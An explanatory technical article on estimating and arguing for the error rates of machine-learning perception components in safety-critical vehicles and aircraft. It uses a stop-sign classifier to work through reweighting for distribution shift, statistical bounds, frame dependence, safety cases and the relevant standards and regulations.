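Suppose an estimator predicts a 4.0% error rate for 100,000 operating images. On a random 1,000 of them it predicts 3.8%, but labelling shows that the true rate is 6.1%. Adding the difference of 2.3 percentage points to 4.0% gives a corrected rate of 6.3%. Because the labelled sample corrects the estimator's bias, a poor estimator can make the result less precise but doesn't bias it. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the technique to true and false positive rates, including under covariate shift. The technique greatly reduces the number of labels needed only if the estimator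 can identify which individual images the classifier gets wrong. When the mistakes are confident, as with the scooters, it can't identify them, and the team will need nearly as many labels as before.

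## Comparing the measured error rate with the rate the system needs

Engineers can measure a classifier's error rate on a labelled sample of operating images. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how often the system encounters the objects it must recognise and on what happens after a mistake. Engineers therefore have to work out the highest error rate the system can tolerate and compare it with the rate to expect in operation. The expected rate can be several times the rate measured on the test set if the test set has a different mix of weather, light or classes from the operating data.

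### From a tolerable hazard to an error rate per sign

A hypothetical car must stop at stop signs. The hazard is that it drives into a junction without stopping while other traffic is crossing. Under its risk analysis, this may happen at most once in a million hours of driving.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of the hazard | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Stop signs at which crossing traffic is close | 1 in 10 |
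| Tolerable rate of running a stop sign | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Part of that rate left for the classifier, after the camera, computer and brakes | 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Stop signs on the route | 10 per hour |
| Missed signs that the car's digital map also lacks | 1 in 200 |

In general, if L is the failure rate allowed for the classifier, D the number of objects per hour, and q the probability that nothing else corrects a miss, then:

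tolerable false negative rate = L / (D × q)

For the car, this is 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (10 × 0.005) = 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 10,000.

The required error rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per image or per sign. Lohn calculated that a system processing ten images per second needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail less than once in a thousand hours, if every wrong label counts as a failure. On the same assumptions, the car's limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow one error in 3.6 billion images. A requirement per sign is far easier to meet, because most images show no stop sign and the map corrects most misses.

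q is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, multiplies the perception error rate by a similar factor. To get this factor, it multiplies the share of driving time in each speed range by the probability of a dangerous traffic situation at that speed, then adds up the products. This assumes that the classifier misses equally many objects at every speed, which the paper notes may not hold entirely. The car's map raises a similar problem. A newly installed sign is likely to be missing from the map, and if it also has a new design, the classifier is more likely to miss it. The map would then fail for far more than 1 in 200 of the signs the classifier misses.

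Real projects use fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses one for an aircraft braking system that recognises a sign on the ground. The tree allows the sign detector to malfunction in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. It has separate branches for missing alerts and needless alerts, so a limit on overall accuracy would not be enough.

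The tolerable hazard rate often comes from a comparison with people. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) mentions studies whose targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. Moving from the lowest target to the highest would tighten the car's requirement from 1 missed sign in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

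### The failure classes of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure rates. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give these ranges:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per use | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
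| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The rates per use apply to functions needed at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The car needs its function ten times an hour, so the hourly rates apply, and its limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is the upper end of SIL 1. If the classifier's error rate were compared with the "per use" column instead, a miss rate of 5% would seem to satisfy SIL 1, but at ten signs an hour and without a map, the car would run a stop sign every two hours on average.

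Higher safety integrity levels (SILs) require very low error rates. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses a standard for safety-critical sensors to derive the performance a component needs from the hourly failure limit and the demand rate. For SIL 3, the minimum it calculates is 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which allows one failure in 40 million.

A classifier does not achieve a SIL by meeting such a number, because the ranges apply to the whole safety function, from sensor to brake, and Lundteigen and Rausand give them for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out valve. For software, the standard relies mainly on suitable development and testing techniques. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, which reproduces an explanation by the standard's publisher, explains that software doesn't wear out, so all of its failures are systematic: they come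 from how people designed, built or used it. A numerical demonstration is in general possible only for random hardware failures. Ladkin's *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) adds that the standard deliberately attaches no probabilities to systematic failures and instead rates components by a non-numerical "systematic capability".

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that if a safety function has a required failure rate, the software that performs it has a requirement too, and someone should show that the software meets it. They also explain how a program that always gives the same output for the same input can have a failure probability. Its inputs are random, so the probability of failure is the probability of receiving an input that the program handles wrongly. For an image classifier, this means that a change in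 the weather can change the failure rate even if the software stays the same.

The ranges above come from the standard's second edition, published in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third edition. The new edition clarifies how artificial intelligence falls within its scope, according to Genorma's catalogue entry for the draft, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

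### Reweighting by operating condition

The car's developers test the classifier on 10,000 images, each of a different stop sign, so the misclassification rate is also the false negative rate. They find 31 errors and report 0.31%. Most of the images show clear weather by day, because those are the easiest to collect. Records from the fleet show a different mix in operation:

| Condition | Test images | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval | Share of operation | Contribution (points) |
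|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,700 | 19 | 0.2% | 0.12% to 0.31% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Night | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Fog | 100 | 8 | 8% | 3.5% to 15% | 5% | 0.40 |

The developers calculate the operating error rate by weighting each stratum's error rate by its share of operation:

operating error rate = 0.80 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.86%

This is almost three times the reported figure, although the network and its error rate in each condition are the same. The car operates in fog only 5% of the time, but fog causes nearly half of the errors. The tolerable rate is 0.01%. If the car has only one chance to recognize each sign, the classifier misses signs at 86 times that rate overall and 20 times that rate in clear weather.

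The calculation assumes that each stratum's test images resemble the operating images in that stratum. If the developers filmed fog with 300 metres of visibility and the fleet often drives with 80 metres, the 8% error rate is too low. Each image must also belong to exactly one stratum. Foggy images taken at night need either their own stratum or a rule that assigns them to either fog or night, and the fleet records must follow the same rule.

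The share of operation in each condition also needs checking. If fog makes up 8% of operation and clear weather 77%, the operating error rate is 1.09%. A team can get these shares from weather records and clocks without labelling images, so it can update the estimate every month. Lohn's proposed failure rates by degree of shift depend on the same kind of records.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the total

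The fog figure rests on eight errors, and its interval runs from about 3.5% to 15%. With the other two rates fixed, this alone puts the operating error rate anywhere between about 0.6% and 1.2%. To include the uncertainty in all three strata, write wₖ for a stratum's share of operation, eₖ for its error rate and nₖ for its number of test images:

half-width of the 95% interval = 1.96 × √(Σ wₖ² × eₖ(1 − eₖ) / nₖ)

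The result is 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for the original error rate of 0.31%. The night images contribute slightly more to this result than the fog images do, because night is three times as common in operation and its error rate was estimated from only four errors.

A symmetric interval fits poorly when there are so few errors, because the true error rate can be much higher than the estimate but not much lower. A better method uses the intervals in the table. For each stratum, the engineer multiplies the distance from the error rate to the upper limit by the stratum's share of operation. The engineer then squares these products, adds them, and takes the square root, which gives the distance from the total error rate of 0.86% to its upper limit. The same calculation with the lower limits gives the lower limit of the total. The resulting interval is about 0.5% to 1.4%.

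The engineer should compare the upper limit with the tolerable rate. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends using an upper bound on the error in a hazard analysis, not the measured error. If the car's requirement were 1%, the estimate of 0.86% would not be enough to establish that the car meets it, because the test is also consistent with a true rate of 1.4%.

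More clear-weather images would hardly help, because that stratum contributes only about 3% of the variance. For a fixed total number of images, the half-width is smallest when nₖ is proportional to wₖ × √(eₖ(1 − eₖ)). For this car, that is about 5,100 clear images, 3,000 at night and 1,900 in fog. The total is still 10,000, but the half-width falls from 0.40 to 0.14 points.

### Conditions with no test images

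Suppose that 2% of the fleet's driving is in snow and the test set has no snow images. The error rate in snow could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the operating error rate is between:

0.98 × 0.86% + 0.02 × 0% = 0.84%

0.98 × 0.86% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.84%

Leaving snow out and scaling the other shares up to 100% would give 0.86% again. This assumes that snow is as hard as the average of the other conditions, and a reader who sees only the total won't notice the assumption. It is better to report the range, or to give the error rate for the covered 98% and state that the rest is untested.

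The best remedy is to collect snow images, and even a small number narrows the range considerably. If the classifier makes 5 errors on 50 snow images, the upper limit for snow is about 22%, and snow can add at most about 0.4 points to the total instead of 2. If the team can't get any snow images, it can remove snow from the ODD, but the car then needs a reliable way to detect snow and stop driving autonomously. The team can use the 8% measured in fog as a guess for snow in a planning document, but not as evidence of safety.

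When a stratum has only a few images and no errors, a team that enters its error rate as 0% will underestimate the upper limit on the error rate. For example, no errors in 50 images is compatible with an error rate of about 6%.

### Importance weighting

Stratified reweighting gives every image in a stratum the same weight. Importance weighting is the general version, with a weight for each image. If p(x) is the probability of an image under the test distribution and q(x) its probability in operation, then:

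w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

estimated operating error = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × (1 if f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ, otherwise 0)

Because p(x) × w(x) = q(x), weighting the test images makes each kind count in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. In the car example, the weight is 0.80/0.97 = 0.82 for clear images, 0.15/0.02 = 7.5 for night and 0.05/0.01 = 5 for fog. The 31 errors then count as 19 × 0.82 + 4 × 7.5 + 8 × 5 = 86, and dividing by the 10,000 test images gives 0.86% again.

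Importance weighting assumes a covariate shift, in which each image keeps its correct label. It also needs the distributions to overlap, so that every kind of image that occurs in operation has some chance of being in the test set. In the example, images taken in snow violate this condition because their p(x) is zero. No weight can correct for their absence, and the formula leaves out the errors in snow.

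Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in the test set. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for the car is about 4,900, so weighting the 10,000 images has about the same effect as discarding half of them. The real loss is greater, because the formula assumes that errors are equally common at every weight, whereas most of the car's errors are on images with high weights. A random sample of only about 2,000 images from operation would give an interval as wide as the one above.

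Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for individual photographs, so practitioners estimate the weights. They can train a domain classifier on equal numbers of test and operating images. If it gives an image probability c of coming from operation, the image's weight is c/(1 − c). This works only if many of these probabilities are well away from 0 and 1. Suppose the domain classifier gives 9,999 of the 10,000 test images a 0.1% probability of coming from operation, and gives the remaining one 99.9%. The weights are then about 0.001 and 999, so the effective sample size is 1.02 and the estimated error rate depends almost entirely on whether the image classifier labelled that one image correctly.

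Averaging the weights over the test set is a simple check for this problem. Correct weights average about 1, but these average 0.1, which shows that the weighted test images cover only a small part of operation. Since networks can often identify an image's source almost perfectly, weights for broad conditions such as night and fog are usually safer than weights for single images.

### Removing test images to match operation

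Both kinds of weighting need information about the operating images, which a car may not be able to store or send. Cheng and colleagues propose recording only how strongly some of the network's neurons respond. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose some neurons in a late layer and divide the range of possible values of each neuron into bins. The pixel values have fixed limits, so a program can calculate limits for each neuron by passing them through the network layer by layer.
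2. During operation, count how often each neuron's value falls into each bin. The car needs to keep only these counts, which also protects the privacy of people in the images.
3. Calculate the same counts for the test images. The two datasets are similar enough if, for every neuron and every bin, the shares of images differ by at most a tolerance ε.
4. If they are not similar enough, find the smallest set of test images whose removal makes them so.
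5. Measure the error rate again on the remaining test images.

The fourth step is difficult because removing an image changes the counts for every neuron. The image may come from a bin with too many images for one neuron but too few for another. Cheng and colleagues express the task as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist. Each removable image has a variable that is 1 if the solver removes it and 0 if not. The solver minimises the sum of these variables while keeping every difference within ε.

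They tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Sevens, eights and nines made up a much larger share of their test set than of the 5,300 images that simulated operation. With 20 neurons, a tolerance of 1 percentage point and up to 20,000 removable images, the solver usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop. In most runs, removing images brought the test set's mix of digits closer to the mix in operation, although the solver used only neuron values, without labels from operation. This is encouraging, but they compared only class frequencies and didn't check the estimated error rate against the true one. They also created the shift by changing the mix of digits, so the trial doesn't show how the method would handle fog or a new camera.

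The method depends on the neurons responding to whatever changes the error rate. If a new type of sign activates them in the same way as a familiar one, the counts and the estimate don't change. Matching each neuron separately can also miss changes in how their activations combine. Suppose that two neurons are both high for half of the test images and both low for the other half. In operation, exactly one of them is high for each image, and each is high for half of the images. Each neuron's counts are the same in both datasets, but the datasets have no combination in common.

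The tolerance also hides small changes. A condition that makes up 0.5% of operation can't shift any bin by more than half a point, so a test set could omit it entirely and still be within a tolerance of 1 point. If the classifier fails on all of those images, they add 0.5 points to the operating error rate, which is 50 times the maximum error rate acceptable for the car.

Removing images also wastes data. To reach 80% clear, 15% night and 5% fog by removal alone, the developers could keep all 200 night images but only about 1,070 clear and 67 foggy ones. This would discard 87% of the test set and raise the half-width from 0.40 to about 0.49 points. Weighting is therefore the better choice if a team already knows the conditions of its operating images. Cheng and colleagues' method is useful when the car can report only neuron counts.

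### When the classes become rarer

The mix of classes can change too. Suppose a different classifier separates stop signs from other signs. It recognises 95% of stop signs, a share called its sensitivity, and its false positive rate is 1%. In a label shift, both of these rates stay the same, but the share of stop signs (the prevalence) changes. The table gives the results for 10,000 signs:

| Prevalence | Stop signs found | Stop signs missed | False alarms | Precision | Overall error |
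|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 50 | 99% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% | 1.04% |

Precision, the share of "stop sign" answers that are right, falls by half because the other signs, which cause the false alarms, are now far more common. The overall error rate also falls, from 3% to 1.04%, because the classifier is wrong less often on other signs than on stop signs. A team that monitors only overall error would therefore see an improvement even though about half of the vehicle's stops would be needless.

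With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the formula is:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

To reach a precision of 90% at a prevalence of 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, a ninth of its current value. Developers could achieve this by having the classifier label an image as a stop sign only when the score is very high, but it would then miss more real stop signs. They should therefore set the threshold using the prevalence in operation, not the equal class sizes of a typical test set.

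If the shift really is a label shift, the team can estimate the new prevalence without labels. Suppose the classifier answers "stop sign" for 1.94% of the signs in operation. This share must equal πs + (1 − π)f, so:

π = (1.94% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 1%

The estimate is wrong if fog has also lowered the sensitivity or a new type of billboard has raised the false positive rate. A rise in false alarms, for example, would look like a rise in stop signs. A small labelled sample can show whether either rate has changed.

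### How many images it takes to show a low error rate

Suppose the developers improve their network and want to show that it misses at most 1 stop sign in 10,000. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

95% upper bound on the error rate = 3/n

The developers therefore need about 30,000 stop signs without a single error. At ten signs an hour, that takes 3,000 hours of driving. If they do find errors, the bound rises:

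| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Images needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

Testers must choose the number of images and the number of permitted errors before the test. If they keep adding images after each error until the upper bound on the error rate is low enough, the chance of accepting a bad classifier is higher than 5%. If they retrain the network after an error, they have a new classifier and must restart the test with new images.

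A network that only just meets the requirement, with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing the test by labelling all 30,000 images correctly. To have a 90% chance, its true error rate must be about 1 in 285,000. Allowing a few errors and testing more images would make a good network more likely to pass.

For error rates this low, a team should use the bounds in the table instead of the usual formula for a confidence interval. If the classifier makes no errors in the test, the usual formula gives a half-width of 0, however few images the team has tested. *The missing link* (2021), a template for safety cases about perception, nevertheless uses that formula to allow for sampling error.

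Stricter requirements soon become impossible to test directly. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. If that limit replaced the car's 10⁻⁵, the developers would need 30 million stop signs and 3 million hours of driving. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate that demonstrating the limit for the whole vehicle from its driving record would take 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would increase the factor of 3 in these figures to 4.6.

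Ladkin and Littlewood say these numbers hold only if the test inputs are independent, the tests reveal every failure, and the distribution of inputs is identical, not merely similar, to the one in future use. In their example, a certain combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode. Records of normal use may never contain that combination. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software fails each time, even though the two input distributions are otherwise the same. Similarly, a classifier that made no errors on 30,000 old stop signs could fail every time it sees a new design. Identical distributions are almost impossible to achieve on public roads, so a result such as "below 1 in 10,000" should always come with the period, places and conditions it covers.

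The standard's statistical guidance, in Annex D of Part 7, contains little warning of this, and Ladkin and Littlewood call it sparse and sometimes misleading. The third edition will revise the annex with new wording, explanations and examples, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

### Why ten frames are not ten independent chances

A car usually sees a stop sign in many frames, not just one. Suppose a classifier misses the sign in 5% of frames, the car has ten frames in which to recognise it, and one correct frame is enough to make the car stop. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing the sign in all ten would be:

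0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

If the errors depend entirely on the sign, so that the classifier misses 5% of signs in every frame and the others in none, the car misses 5% of signs. Both cases have the same error rate per frame, so with that rate alone, the share of signs the car misses could be anywhere from one in ten trillion to one in twenty.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of signs in every frame, perhaps because they are faded or half covered by leaves. It misses each of the other signs in about 4% of frames, and these errors are independent from frame to frame. The frame error rate is still 5%, but the car misses just over 1% of signs, almost all of them from the first group. The share of signs the car misses therefore depends almost entirely on how many signs the classifier misses in every frame.

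Distribution shift tends to increase this number. A reflection or a passing lorry may spoil only one frame, but an unfamiliar sign is unfamiliar in every frame. Dense fog also lasts for the whole approach, although the sign becomes clearer as the car gets closer. A team that calculates 0.05¹⁰ therefore makes its largest mistake under the conditions that differ most from its training data.

The same question arises for trackers, which link detections of an object over time. In the scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a 5% miss rate, the probability of missing the stopped car in every frame of a given 14-frame run is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ if the errors are independent and 5% if they are completely dependent.

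For the car with an operating error rate of 0.86% per image, this dependence determines whether the classifier is good enough. If that rate holds in each of ten frames, the car meets its limit of 1 missed sign in 10,000 only if no more than about 1 in 86 single-frame errors come from signs that the classifier gets wrong in all ten frames. A test set with one image per sign can't measure that share.

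Accepting a detection in one frame as enough also increases false alarms. With a false positive rate of 1% per frame and independent errors, the car would mistake 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of other signs for stop signs at least once in ten frames. Requiring detections in several frames reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed signs. The team should test the rule that the car will use.

To measure the rate of missed signs, the team records whole approaches, runs the classifier and the tracker on every frame, and counts each sign once. The sample size is then the number of signs, not the number of frames. If 30,000 frames show 3,000 signs in ten frames each, a test with no missed signs supports only an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the miss rate. Repeated approaches to the same sign count as one sign, unless the car will return to the same signs in operation.

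## Using the accuracy figure as evidence in a safety case

A safety case needs a claim, evidence for it, and the assumptions that connect the two. Suppose a carmaker uses the stop-sign classifier from the last section to warn a human driver, and its hazard analysis allows the warning system to miss at most 2% of stop signs.

- The claim is that the classifier misses at most 2% of the stop signs it receives within its ODD.
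- The evidence is a test with 31 errors on 10,000 signs. Weighted by operating conditions, it gives an error rate of 0.86%, with an upper limit of 1.4%.
- The assumption is that, in each condition, the test images are a fair sample of the signs that the fleet will meet.

The safety claim assumes that the test images resemble those the classifier will see in use. If they don't, the claim can be false even when the test is correct. The assumption therefore needs its own evidence, such as fleet records of weather and time of day, proof that the test and production cameras are the same, and a small labelled sample from a pilot fleet. Many reports don't state the assumption, so nobody is responsible for checking it.

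### Rewriting "the classifier is 99% accurate"

The claim "The classifier is 99% accurate" fits the carmaker's results, but an assessor can't check it. The classifier correctly labelled 99.7% of the test signs, an estimated 99.1% of the signs in operation, and only 92% of the signs in fog. The table gives a version of the claim that an assessor can check. Some of its details are invented because the earlier example didn't include them.

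| Part of the claim | Wording | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, compressed, running on the car's own computer | Compare file checksums |
| Task | Labels cut-outs of stop signs at least 30 pixels wide; excludes signs that the detector missed | Inspect the rejected cut-outs |
| Conditions | Spanish public roads; clear weather, night, and fog with at least 100 metres of visibility | Compare with the ODD |
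| Data source | 10,000 different signs, recorded by the production camera from March 2025 to February 2026 | Trace 50 random images to their recordings |
| Split | No location appears in both the test set and the training or validation set | Search the location records for matches |
| Errors | 19 of 9,700 in clear weather, 4 of 200 at night, 8 of 100 in fog | Rerun the test |
| Weights | 80%, 15% and 5%, from a year of fleet records | Recalculate them from the records |
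| Result | 0.86% missed, 95% interval 0.5% to 1.4% | Recalculate it |
| Known gaps | No snow, no temporary signs, one image per sign | Compare with the ODD and the hazard analysis |

The carmaker has to deal with each gap by collecting the missing images, removing the condition from the ODD, or showing that another part of the system prevents the hazard. The last gap limits the claim to single images, not whole approaches.

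The carmaker should also state which result would make it withdraw the claim. For example, it could promise to label a random sample of 1,000 stop signs from the first months of operation and to withdraw the claim if the classifier misses 21 or more. If the true miss rate were 1.4%, a result that bad would occur less than 5% of the time.

### The requirements in BSI's stop-sign example

BSI, the UK's national standards body, has published a longer worked example. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles to a network that finds and classifies signs for a self-driving car in the UK. The safety argument has five fragments, and a fault in any of them weakens the whole argument. They cover the safety requirements, their translation into requirements for the network, the data,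 the choice of model, and the verification.

The requirements start from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers convert this into a permitted probability of missing any one sign, then consider how many frames the car needs and how far away it must start braking. The result is three requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
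- Where there is no stop sign, the network must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The network must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95% requirement sets the share of frames the network must classify correctly, so a network can meet it and still miss 5% of signs entirely. If the car passes 200 signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss only one, such a network would miss ten.

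The share of frames the network gets right also depends on how long the car spends near each sign. If 90% of the frames come from cars queuing at the junction, and the network gets all of these right, it can fail in half of the remaining frames and still reach 95%. Those remaining frames show the approach, when the car has to decide whether to brake. A requirement for each approach, such as "detects the sign before the last safe braking point", would avoid both problems.

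The false-detection requirement could mean either that the network must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames, or that it must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. Under the first reading, a camera with ten frames a second could still produce almost 360 false detections an hour, which later software would have to remove. The second reading permits any number of false signs reported with 98% confidence. An assessor should ask for an unambiguous version of the requirement before looking at any result.

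### From three requirements to one score

Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. To calculate it, testers lower the network's confidence threshold step by step. At each step, they record the recall (the share of real signs found) and the precision (the share of detections that are right). A detection counts as right only if its box overlaps enough with the true box. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas across all classes.

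A score of 0.90 doesn't guarantee detection in 95% of frames. A network could find the stop sign in 90% of frames, miss it in the other 10% at any threshold, and never report a false one. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 90%, so the area under its precision-recall curve would be 0.90. The network would pass, although it misses the sign in twice as many frames as the first requirement allows. The score also measures position by the overlap of boxes in the image, not in metres.

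Hawkins recognises this problem and requires the developers to use distances calculated from the video to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. A simpler safeguard is to use the score to compare models and to test the three requirements separately. The network must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, hidden signs and damaged signs.

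### Datasets and independence in the example

The developers in the example use about 52,000 camera images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. They set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. Five data requirements apply, and the example explains how the developers check each one:

| Data requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Accept a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
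| All signs occur on UK roads | Remove images of signs that the UK does not use |
| Boxes contain the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | Train the annotators and check random samples |
| Every UK sign has an equal number of images | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and remove surplus speed limits |
| Every workable combination of conditions is present | Add synthetic images where heavy rain is too rare |

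A dataset can meet the second requirement without representing the conditions in which the system will operate. Removing German signs leaves only signs that the UK also uses, but it doesn't add any that exist only in the UK. A dataset with equal numbers of images for every UK sign would need those too. The camera check has a similar weakness, because two cameras with the same resolution can differ in colour, sharpness and noise. Only a comparison on labelled images can show whether those differences change the error rate.

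The internal test set may also contain images of the same physical signs as the training set, because the developers set aside 20% of the images in each class without keeping images of each sign together. They start from a network that an autonomous truck used, so the truck's training images need the same overlap check. They then try many candidate models on the internal test set and choose the one with the best balance of missed signs and false detections, so the chosen model's score on that set is probably too high.

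The example deals with the last problem by using a separate verification dataset, created by people who took no part in the development. This is the strongest part of its evidence, since those people have less reason to choose images that suit the network. But the two teams could still film the same streets, so the verification team should also record which places and drives its images came from.

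The verification team adds images taken at the extremes of the permitted conditions, and images of combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If it can't obtain real images, it alters existing ones. If the originals came from the development data, the test reuses scenes from development, and the measured accuracy may be too high.

### What the verification would establish on UK roads

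In the published result, the chosen model scores at least 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. The developers obtain this result with DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification, which proves mathematically how a network behaves over a whole range of changes to an image. Such a proof is valid only for the images and haze formula it covers, not for real fog.

The developers also need to relate the haze scale to real fog. The network must meet its requirement in "high" fog, but the example doesn't convert 0.5 into metres of visibility or match it to one of the four fog categories. If 0.5 corresponds to medium fog, the network fails the requirement for high fog. In that case, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers to report the failure to the engineers of the whole vehicle, who could restrict the car to lighter fog. Another aim in the example is to show that the network spots stop signs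 in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, which would require testing people on the same images.

If the developers carried out these steps well, they would have good evidence that the network works on images like the German ones, including those with moderate artificial haze, but they would not know its error rate on UK roads. The country, the camera and the fog all change between the test and operation, and the verification set overrepresents extreme conditions, so the measured error rate could be higher or lower than the rate on UK roads.

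The developers could get the missing evidence from a modest number of recordings. Suppose they use the production camera to record 600 approaches to different stop signs, chosen at random from UK operation. If the car misses none, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 3/600, or 0.5%, which matches the invented limit of one missed sign in 200. Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that real developers would repeat, so these gaps are tasks for a later pass.

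### Which rules are binding

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only binding law among the documents discussed here. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Their instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. The main data requirement, in Article 10, is that training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, taking into account the place and setting of use.

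The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act and to the EU's main aviation regulation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Cars and aircraft are regulated mainly under their own safety legislation rather than the Act, so Articles 10 and 15 don't apply to them directly. Future rules for vehicles and aviation must still take those articles into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for this in aviation. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA describes as a response to the part of the Act that includes both articles.

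EASA (2026) dates the notice to 10 November 2025. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for a second proposal, which would connect the general framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until EASA adopts it.

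Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA states that the paper isn't definitive, but lets applicants use it to prepare for approval until there are formal rules. EASA may also refer to it in individual certification projects, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it. A draft of Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026).

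The industry standards are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them. BSI's example follows ISO/PAS 8800, a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Its first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), was published in December 2024. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part of the vehicle is broken, such as when a working camera and network fail to recognise a sign in low sun.

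In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International (2025) presented slides that month giving a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A team that wants to cite the standard should first check whether it has been published.

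### What the rules ask of test data

| Document | Force | Main demands relevant to test data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, but only indirectly for cars and aircraft | Representative data; stated accuracy |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Data that represent operation; independent datasets; traceable sources; monitoring in service |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Correct, complete and representative data for training and verification |
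| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Data requirements linked to safety requirements; a search for gaps in the data; pass and fail criteria for each test |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | A search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour |

The wording for NPA 2025-07 comes from EASA's explanation in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA also told Halldale that systems in certified environments are not allowed to keep learning during operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change.

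Requiring a dataset to be representative is easier than measuring whether it is. In *MLEAP*, a research project commissioned by EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect these two properties, and none of the methods could isolate even a few of them. Experts always had to analyse the results. A statement in a certificate or software report that a dataset is representative therefore deserves little weight on its own.

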